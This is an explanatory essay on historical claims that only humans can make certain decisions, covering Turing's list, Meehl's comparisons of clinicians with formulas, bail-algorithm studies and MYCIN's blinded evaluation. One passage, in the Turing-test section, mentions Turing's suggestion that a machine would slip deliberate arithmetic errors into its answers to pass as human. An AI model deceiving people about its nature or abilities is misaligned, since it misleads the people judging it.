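# Claims about what only human decision-makers could do, and how they fared

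## What does it mean to say that only a human can decide something?

Since the first electronic computers appeared in the 1940s, people have named judgments they expected only humans could make, such as diagnosing a patient, sentencing a defendant or making a scientific discovery. Some of these claims have failed and others still stand. Many are hard to assess because nobody said at the time what would count against them.

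Geoffrey Jefferson, a British brain surgeon, made one of the earliest such claims in a 1949 lecture. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted the lecture in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he proposed the test that now bears his name, in which a questioner converses in writing and tries to tell a machine from a person. Jefferson had asked for more than that. A reader can judge a sonnet but can't inspect the feeling behind it, and Jefferson had already ruled out accepting a machine's signs of feeling as evidence.

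He made an *in-principle claim*, that no machine could ever make the judgment, because of what machines are. A *performance claim* is the more modest claim that machines will not match people's results on a named task, either by a given date or ever. Fox (2024) cites an example in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the claim that no machine would ever beat a top-ranked professional at the board game Go.

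A *partnership claim* is a claim that a person working with a machine will do better than the machine alone, for example that a doctor who consults a diagnostic program will prescribe better than the program would by itself. It is easy to confuse with approval of the arrangement. In a survey by James Riley and Simon Friis of Harvard Business School, 94–96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* Someone can endorse such a tool without believing that a person using it will get better results than the tool alone.

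An *authority claim* holds that a person ought to make the decision, or by law must, however well a machine performs. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might even get some of them right, but he held that "they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in Moor, 1979, *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*).

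The opposite forecast, that machines will soon take over a task or an occupation, is a *replacement prediction*. A famous example is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists. A less famous one, from 2011, was that AIs would replace scientists and "other thinking professions" within a decade.

The meaning of "machine" changed over time. An *expert system* applies rules that programmers wrote after interviewing human experts. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections, had more than 200 such rules. In *machine learning*, programmers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules. A *large language model* is a machine-learning system trained on vast amounts of text that can answer, reason and act through language. A claim that was sound about MYCIN may be false of a language model, and the people who made such claims seldom said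 which kind of machine they meant.

### Can and should

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions competently, but only one has the power, which comes from an election rather than a test of skill. Moor argued that ability is an empirical matter, which can be settled by looking at a decision-maker's record and the justifications it can give, while power is a question of values.

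So a good trial can refute a performance claim without affecting an authority claim. The University of Oxford's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* puts forward the objection that a computer that has never felt pain cannot grasp the full weight of moral reasons. This is an authority claim, since the objection is expressly not that the computer would decide worse. Accuracy figures therefore cannot answer it. Answering it requires arguing about whether, and why, the right to decide depends on this kind of understanding.

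Moor himself thought that how well computers perform should affect what they are allowed to decide. He imagined computers that drove cars with far fewer deaths than people did, and an accident rate that soared whenever people overrode them. He argued that there would then be a persuasive moral case for removing the override. The one decision he would always withhold from computers is the choice of our basic goals and values. A later reply, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that values are too intertwined with computer decision-making to be kept separate, so even this modest limit may be impossible to maintain in practice.

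People often slide between saying that a machine can't decide something and saying that it shouldn't. One way to separate the two is to ask whether they would still object if the machine got better. Friis and Riley tested this with 2,357 US adults and 940 occupations. Respondents rated a sample of jobs twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, but clergy, childcare workers and therapists stayed off limits. Much of the resistance, then, was a performance claim, even when people put it in moral terms. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered a finer version of the test, in which about 1,500 adults state how large an improvement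 they would need before they accepted an AI judge or an autonomous weapon. Those who would accept neither, however large the improvement, are making an authority claim.

People can also present a moral objection as a practical one. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises research by de Mello and colleagues that found this in opposition to AI in art, legal tools and romantic companionship. The opposition formed a single moral stance that was insensitive to consequences. This finding is about the objectors, and a practical objection can be correct even when the person raising it would not drop it if it were wrong.

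### Scoring a claim

Before scoring a claim, an evaluator has to specify the task, the measure of success, the humans used for comparison, the date and the conditions.

Decisions are easy to judge when their outcomes show whether they were right. Moor called these cases of clear standards and gave the example of betting on horses, where it hardly matters whether a bettor can explain his choices if he keeps picking winners. Under fuzzy standards, as in grading essays or choosing a career, there is no tally of right and wrong answers, so one has to weigh the reasons given. MYCIN's task fell somewhere between the two, since specialists disagree about some treatments. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same experts would have accepted each other's recommendations.

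Whether such a claim holds also depends on whether "as well as a person" means as well as a typical person or as well as the best one alive, since a machine may match a typical person decades before it matches the best. A claim that a machine will never do something can be disproved at any time but never finally confirmed, whereas a prediction that machines will replace people by a given date fails if people are still doing the work then.

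Once these are fixed, a claim can receive one of four verdicts. It may have *failed*, or it may have *held so far*. It may also have *held for a reason other than the one given*. Suppose someone said in 1990 that people would still be trying criminal cases in 2020 because no program could weigh evidence. People were still trying them in 2020, but if the law would have required this whatever programs could do, the correct forecast doesn't support the argument behind it. Finally, a claim is *untestable* if its author would accept no observation as evidence against it.

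Philosophical arguments tend to land in that last category, sometimes too quickly. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes give dates for milestones. Replacement predictions with a deadline belong here.
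- Scenarios are conditional: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans say that a given method will work if someone tries it, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan would produce an AI.
- Issues and metastatements cover problems with an approach, or with the whole field, and include claims of sheer impossibility.

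The type determines what a failure looks like. A scenario whose condition never came about has not been tested, however silly it now sounds.

Armstrong and colleagues examine the impossibility claims by looking for the expectation about the world behind each argument. One example is the philosopher John Lucas's 1961 argument from Gödel's theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true sentence that cannot be proved within the system and in effect states its own unprovability. Lucas held that a machine could not recognise the truth of its own such sentence, while a person could. This claim does not limit anything we could observe a machine doing. From the intuition behind it, Armstrong and colleagues draw a weaker prediction, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. That prediction can be investigated, though it still needs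 a measure of what counts as "a problem". They also point to a hidden assumption in Lucas's argument, that a program running on a real computer behaves more like an idealised formal system than like a real person.

They do the same with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. He gives perfect answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program need not understand anything either. He said explicitly that such a computer might behave exactly like a person, but Armstrong and colleagues find three predictions in the surrounding intuitions. The first is that philosophical work on the gap between symbols and meaning would help AI designers. The second is that programs that shuffle symbols with suggestive labels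 like "red" and "block" would not succeed. The third is that a team building its AI out of brain-like components would be more likely to pass the Turing test than a team in an equal position using standard programming.

In 2014 they counted the first two as correct because the field had moved away from symbol manipulation. This is good evidence for the second but rather thin evidence for the first, since engineers can change methods without help from philosophers. They left the third open. It now looks wrong, because Jones and Bergen (2025) report in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that runs on ordinary digital chips, passed the test. A defender could correctly reply that no comparable effort has gone into brain-like hardware. Searle's own conclusion, about understanding, is still untestable.

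Someone extracting a claim from a text can distort it, either by exaggerating it to make an opponent look absurd or by weakening it to protect a friend. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge people by what they wrote at the time. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible, they judged his 1965 paper instead. Independent scoring also helps. Nine volunteers found about 42% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 true or weakly true, while reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned gave him 102 out of 108.

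### Turing's list

Turing collected claims about machines of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X included being kind, having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love and doing something really new. He wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, single-purpose and very short of storage. Four of the items show how differently such claims fare when someone tries to judge whether they have held up.

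One claim on Turing's list was that a machine could not *learn from experience*, which here means getting better at a task because of its own past attempts. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did this by the early 1960s. It scored board positions with a formula, played many games, some against itself, and adjusted the weight of each term based on how play went. It began as a poor player and, according to Moor, eventually beat a human champion. Moor noted that one win is weak evidence that the program was better than champions, but its improvement was enough to disprove the claim about learning.

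*Use words properly.* Jones and Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once and then say which was the person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. That was with instructions to play a particular character. Without them the figure fell to 36%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. A score sheet that left out the conditions could report either number. Still, the lower one does not rescue the claim. The model had the same command of English in both conditions, and what it lacked in the second was a persona. Passing for human in conversation requires using words properly, but one can use words properly and be an obvious machine. This claim failed as well, at least for short written conversation with ordinary people. (Bergen says that the models won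 partly by making mistakes like a person's. Turing had expected this, and suggested that a machine playing his game would slip errors into its arithmetic on purpose.)

Whether a model seems to tell right from wrong as well as a person depends on almost every choice the scorer makes. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with lay people on 12 moral dilemmas from the existing literature. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of five measures, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each case. The researchers then wrote new cases that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the second result may not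 hold for later ones.

Professional philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider, and models' free-form answers had met only about 70% of the items. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) instead asked three leading models to write their own checklists, which covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points. I would not rely heavily on that range, because LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 86%. Since it beat one of the leading models, the test probably doesn't measure the difficult part of moral judgment.

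As a claim about the quality of answers, the claim that only a human can decide something failed when models were compared with lay people on textbook dilemmas, but it held in 2025 for several models on messier cases. Some people mean more by the phrase. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current language models lack it. Good answers do not show otherwise, so no test of outputs can settle the claim in this stronger sense.

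One such claim is that a machine could never enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought that a machine might be made to enjoy them, but that any attempt would be idiotic. One could build a robot that picks out strawberries, prefers them to turnips and remarks on how good they are. Anyone who holds the claim will answer, as Jefferson did, that the robot is only signalling enjoyment. Turing replied that by this standard nobody can know that other people enjoy anything, and that we follow a polite convention that they do. His reply is fair, but it gives no way to measure enjoyment, so the claim remains untestable. Turing suspected that many of the other claims were disguised versions of the same claim about consciousness.

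### Why famous failures are a bad sample

Turing chose the items, and he was arguing against them. His friend Robin Gandy said that *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* was meant less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda", a remark Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to the paper. The share of items that failed is therefore weak evidence of how often such claims fail, though this doesn't make the list unfair to any particular claim.

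The same goes for most later collections. Fox reviews pronouncements that no machine would ever do X, finds that many proved wrong, and suggests that perhaps all of them are naive or unimaginative. But people quote a prediction when an event makes it look foolish. When a machine beats a Go professional, somebody looks up who said that it couldn't, whereas no such event prompts anyone to look up a claim that still stands.

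Fox goes on to name two exceptions himself. No machine will break the laws of physics, and none will compute a function that is uncomputable in the mathematical sense. These are in-principle claims in good health, and they never appear in anthologies of blunders. (They don't mark out anything for humans, either. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and Moor remarks that people seem to be under the same restriction.)

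Replacement predictions are also quoted selectively, but by sceptics. Surveys of dated forecasts do somewhat better because they include predictions whose deadlines have not yet passed as well as those that have already failed, but they still cover only published predictions. Measuring the real failure rate would require recording claims of every kind before anyone knew the outcome, then following the dull ones as carefully as the famous ones.

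## Did expert judgment beat statistical formulas?

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular boy from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He reasoned that the boy would either reoffend or not, and that anyone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which. Many clinicians of the time took a similar view of their patients and thought a formula too crude to assess a whole person.

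Nobody knows all the causes at work in a boy's life, so Allport's argument leaves open who predicts better from what people do know. The performance claim behind it was that an experienced clinician would predict better than a formula. Researchers can test this by having a clinician and a formula predict the same outcomes for the same people, and the claim fails if the formula does at least as well.

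In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practising psychotherapist, reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgment with statistical formulas. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes they predicted ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but predicted more accurately in almost every case (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*). In a study of psychiatric patients' response to shock therapy, the formula was much more accurate than the hospital's staff, even though the staff rated the outcomes themselves, which probably favoured their own predictions. The formula's inputs were rather vague impressions of the kind the psychiatrists were used to forming, so it replaced only the last step of their work, combining those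 impressions into a prediction.

Meehl believed, from theory and from introspection about his own work as a psychotherapist, that clinicians had some unique powers. But he didn't expect those powers to improve their predictions.

### How a formula scores a case

Suppose a university department wants to predict which applicants will do well, and knows each one's admissions test score, undergraduate grades and college's selectivity. These come in different units, so the department first converts each to the number of standard deviations above or below the applicants' average (a standard deviation measures how widely the applicants are spread). Anna's test score is 2 above average, but her grades and her college's selectivity are each 1 below. Ben's test score is 0.6 above average, his grades are 1 above and his college's selectivity is average.

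The department then looks at past students and finds the weights that would have best predicted how they turned out. Say these are 0.5 for the test, 0.3 for grades and 0.2 for the college.

- Anna scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.5.
- Ben scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6.

The formula ranks Ben narrowly ahead of Anna. A committee might take Anna's odd combination of marks as a sign of bored genius or of laziness. The formula can't account for either interpretation, which is what its critics disliked about it.

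By 2000, William Grove and colleagues had pooled 136 comparisons of human judges and formulas, covering many kinds of prediction about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and human judges in 6–16%. The rest were close to ties. Meehl, in a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, put the clinicians' share of wins at no more than 5%, slightly below the published range. The judges' experience made no consistent difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which was supposed to let them see the whole person.

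Some clinicians had called the contest between judgment and formulas artificial, since a sensible practitioner would use both. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with showing that the problem was real, because somebody has to choose when the formula predicts that a patient will recover and the clinician predicts that he won't.

### Why formulas won

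The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the formulas' success hardly depended on finding the best weights. He used the three cues from the example above to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. A correlation of 0 means the predictions are useless, and 1 means they are perfect. A formula with fitted weights reached .38 on students it had not been fitted to, and one that weighted the three cues equally reached .48. The admissions committee's own ratings reached .19. Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the students, so that last figure could easily be off by .4 in either direction, and the comparison with the committee would prove little on its own.

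In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgments, ignoring the true diagnoses, so that it imitated how that psychologist weighed the scales. In 26 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that human judgment is inconsistent. People often reach different conclusions when shown the same file twice, whereas a formula always gives the same answer.

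Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested whether the imitation captures an expert's wisdom and leaves out the errors made on bad days. They built 10,000 formulas for each data set, with weights chosen at random except that every cue had to count in the right direction. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Imitations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
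|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, or better. So the imitations succeeded because they were consistent, and the experts' sense of how much each cue should count added nothing measurable. Fitted weights clearly beat equal ones only in the first row, where 861 patients gave enough data to estimate 11 weights reliably. When there are few past cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data.

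Experts still have an important role, because somebody has to know which cues to look at and whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

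Dawes knew of one published exception to Goldberg's result. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time, against 72% for formulas that imitated them. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for some skewed financial ratios, the formulas beat the officers. A single ratio, of assets to liabilities, was right 80% of the time, more often than the loan officers.

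When the expert and the formula work from the same recorded facts, the claim that the expert predicts better has failed. Its defenders often answered that the researchers had picked the wrong experts. A university vice-president told Dawes that his findings showed only that he had used poor judges. Unless someone produced better judges, defenders could use that reply to dismiss any result, and in Goldberg's study none of the 29 psychologists beat the fitted formula. Robert Holt made a more serious objection, that a clinician's job is more to understand people than to predict what they will do. Dawes answered that understanding someone ought to bring at least some ability to predict.

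Institutions were slow to act on this evidence. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a committee at Oregon use a points system to distribute cuts in fellowships, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had found no politically or ethically defensible way to make the cuts by intuition.

### Judges and bail

Most of these studies asked people to make predictions for research, with nothing at stake, but American judges make real decisions about bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a forecast of whether the defendant would skip court or commit a crime. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning algorithm.

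Judges and algorithms are hard to compare because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a man because of something alarming he did in the courtroom. His record looks harmless, so the algorithm would release him. A researcher who carelessly assumed that he would have behaved as well as released men with similar records would overrate the algorithm.

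The researchers avoided having to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, the researchers can use the algorithm to pick out the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 and treat them as jailed. That leaves 80 released defendants, all with known outcomes, to compare with the 80 that the strict judges released.

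In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may also care about things the algorithm wasn't built to predict, such as violence in particular or racial fairness. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These results are estimates, because no court had handed its decisions over to the algorithm, and the law leaves those decisions with judges. They also compare the algorithm with judges working alone, not with judges who see its advice and may reject it.

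### The broken leg

Meehl himself made the best argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the forecast, even though the formula doesn't take broken legs into account. No one could list in advance every such fact that might matter.

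The example works because the fact is decisive and anyone can check it. Most reasons for overruling a formula are weaker, and a vague sense that this patient is different isn't enough. Suppose a formula answers yes or no and is right 80% of the time. Overruling it improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong. Since only 20% of its answers are wrong overall, the person must find cases in which it errs more than two and a half times as often as usual.

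People overestimate how often they have found such a case, and Dawes suggests some reasons. Exceptions are easy to remember ("I knew someone once with..."). Some judgments also help bring about the outcome they predict. A waiter who expects a small tip from a table may serve it badly and get one, and an admissions officer takes credit for a student whom the programme taught well. A formula's mistakes, meanwhile, are easy to see. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, though Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better.

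Studies of working professionals mostly support this. Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues found that hiring managers who often overruled a recommendation made worse hires. Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The most informative study is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which also summarises the other two and was published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

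"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" examines bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. For each judge, it estimates how many released defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. The comparison holds the share of people released constant so that lenient judges don't look like bad forecasters. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip.

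The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so telling all judges to overrule it less would miss what set these judges apart. They apparently made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant, released before trial, was arrested for a serious violent offence. A court would struggle to identify the better judges from their CVs, because their experience and politics were similar to those of the weaker judges. The one notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

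People sometimes override a recommendation for reasons other than disagreement about the facts. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed official advice is blamed less if the defendant reoffends.

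### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein came to this subject with opposite experiences of expert judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain of them. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, often successfully. He also admired research on nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Interviewers who went through particular cases with them found signs that were not yet in the medical literature, some of them the opposite of those seen in adults.

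The two agreed that intuition is recognition, and that it becomes reliable when the surroundings are regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them. A burning building gives signs that it is about to collapse, but a share price probably gives no usable sign of where it will go next, because traders would already have acted on it. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, since intuitions not based on skill can feel just as compelling.

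Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a similar view by asking which tasks experts do well. They do best when they judge things that don't change, the same problems recur, and they soon learn whether they were right. They do badly when they have to predict how people will behave, each case is different, and they don't learn the result. Armstrong and colleagues, who reproduce his full list, single out feedback as especially important. Shanteau listed livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, admissions officers and court judges among those who perform badly. Nurses and doctors appeared on both lists, because the same person can be expert at one part of a job and not at another.

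The occupations on the second list are largely the ones that researchers in Meehl's tradition had studied, so that research is a poor guide to how a livestock judge would fare against a formula. But an occupation's place on the first list does not show that its experts would beat a formula, either. Klein's colleagues usually compared experts with other people in the same job, and the best person in a profession can still predict less accurately than a formula.

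Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

An experiment on predicting crime shows how much prompt feedback matters. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that ordinary people predicted whether defendants would reoffend as accurately as an algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment under similar conditions, including telling participants at once whether each answer was right. On three other datasets the algorithms predicted more accurately than people, especially when participants got no immediate feedback.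 A bail judge works under worse conditions, because she never finds out whether someone she jailed would have stayed out of trouble.

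## Were the critics of expert systems right?

Unlike the statisticians in Meehl's tradition, the builders of expert systems needed to know how an expert reasons, because they meant to write that reasoning down as rules for a computer to follow. Their best-known critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, thought this could not work for most human skills because skilled people don't follow rules. The neonatal nurses who could spot an infection before they could say how seem to be an example.

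### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which had almost 500 rules by 1978. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives one that is roughly this: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The .6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain) that the expert supplied with the rule. It is not a probability, though the designers drew loosely on probability theory.

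MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it had to identify the organism, so it retrieved every rule that could help identify it, and then every rule that could establish the facts those rules required. It prompted the doctor for information only when no rule could supply it. A doctor who wondered why the information mattered could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply.

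Suppose the laboratory is certain about the stain (1.0), fairly sure about the shape (.8) and a little less sure about the oxygen (.7). MYCIN took the lowest of these, .7, as its confidence that all three conditions held. It then multiplied that by the rule's own .6 to get .42 for *Bacteroides*. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that the program ignored anything at .2 or below, a threshold the designers chose by trial. *Bacteroides* therefore stays in consideration.

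A second rule lists the drugs for *Bacteroides*, from clindamycin and chloramphenicol (.99 each) down to carbenicillin (.27). If the patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, a third rule removes clindamycin, leaving chloramphenicol at the top. MYCIN also checked for reasons to avoid a drug, such as an allergy, and calculated the dose. In van Melle's sample consultation, for a 55-year-old man with a blood infection, it identified four plausible organisms and recommended one drug that covered them all, gentamicin, at 119 mg every eight hours for ten days.

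### The blinded test

MYCIN's preliminary evaluation had left open how its advice compared with that of specialists. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) made that comparison. A doctor unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the organism. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, for a total of ten prescriptions per case.

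Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and didn't know that one prescriber was a computer. Each judge first wrote down his own treatment, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two marks counted as approval.

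| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable (of 80) | Cases approved by most judges (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

Even the best score was low because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's answer.

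MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on just ten cases, so the study better supports the claim that it did as well as a specialist than the claim that it did better. A second measure gives a similar result. In all ten cases, MYCIN's drugs would have worked against the organism that turned out to be responsible, and so would those of three of the five specialists. The county hospital's doctors also chose drugs that worked against the organism in every case, but often by giving several where one or none would have been enough.

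Yu and colleagues attributed the program's success partly to its thoroughness. Once someone had entered a rare disease, the program always considered it. Human prescribers chose ineffective treatment seven times, five of them for the same patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. One clue to the diagnosis was a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before admission. Meehl's formulas had a similar advantage because they were consistent.

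The claim that no program could choose drugs for meningitis as well as a specialist had failed by 1979. But the test left out one part of a doctor's job, because somebody had already examined each patient and decided what to include in the summary.

### Why doctors never used it

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. Its builders had meant to test it on the wards but never did, and they stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978, according to their retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*.

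The builders give their reasons for stopping in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for advice. To get it, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take half an hour or an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, money for adding more medical knowledge was hard to find, and the builders had become more interested in fixing the program's design flaws elsewhere. Their reasons don't include the legal implications, which Yu and colleagues had listed as an open question.

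The team's next program, ONCOCIN, shows how much convenience mattered. It advised on chemotherapy, took five to seven minutes to use and replaced a form that doctors otherwise filled in by hand. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in 1981.

A critic who said in 1975 that no program could match doctors' judgment in choosing antibiotics would have been wrong, though right to predict that doctors would still be making the choice in 1985. The enthusiasts' predictions also fared badly. According to Scientific American, medical AI reached the covers of newsweeklies in the 1970s and 1980s, but programs such as MYCIN then failed to transform patient care. Shortliffe, who helped build MYCIN, blamed unrealistic expectations.

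### Dreyfus's argument

Dreyfus began criticising AI before expert systems existed. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Through Stuart, RAND hired Dreyfus to assess the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would discover an important mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) replied that the field repeatedly had an early success, made large claims and then met unexpected difficulties. Unlike Weizenbaum, whose objection was moral, he was arguing about what computers could do.

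Dreyfus's central example is a bet on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough to decide the bet, and Dreyfus allowed that a machine using only these might beat the average tipster. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every fact that might conceivably matter, and if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness and notice one when it becomes important. Meehl's broken-leg example raises the same difficulty, although Meehl concluded only that people should occasionally overrule a formula.

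Dreyfus's second argument was about language. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled. A computer that needs every item to be definite before it can start could never start, because it could not fix the meaning of one word without first fixing the others. Human readers can begin with vague meanings and make each word only as precise as they need it to be.

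He also thought that people decide which facts are essential based on their needs, and often discover what they needed only when something satisfies that need. A programmer could write a second program to pick out the essential facts for the first, but the second would need a third to do the same for it.

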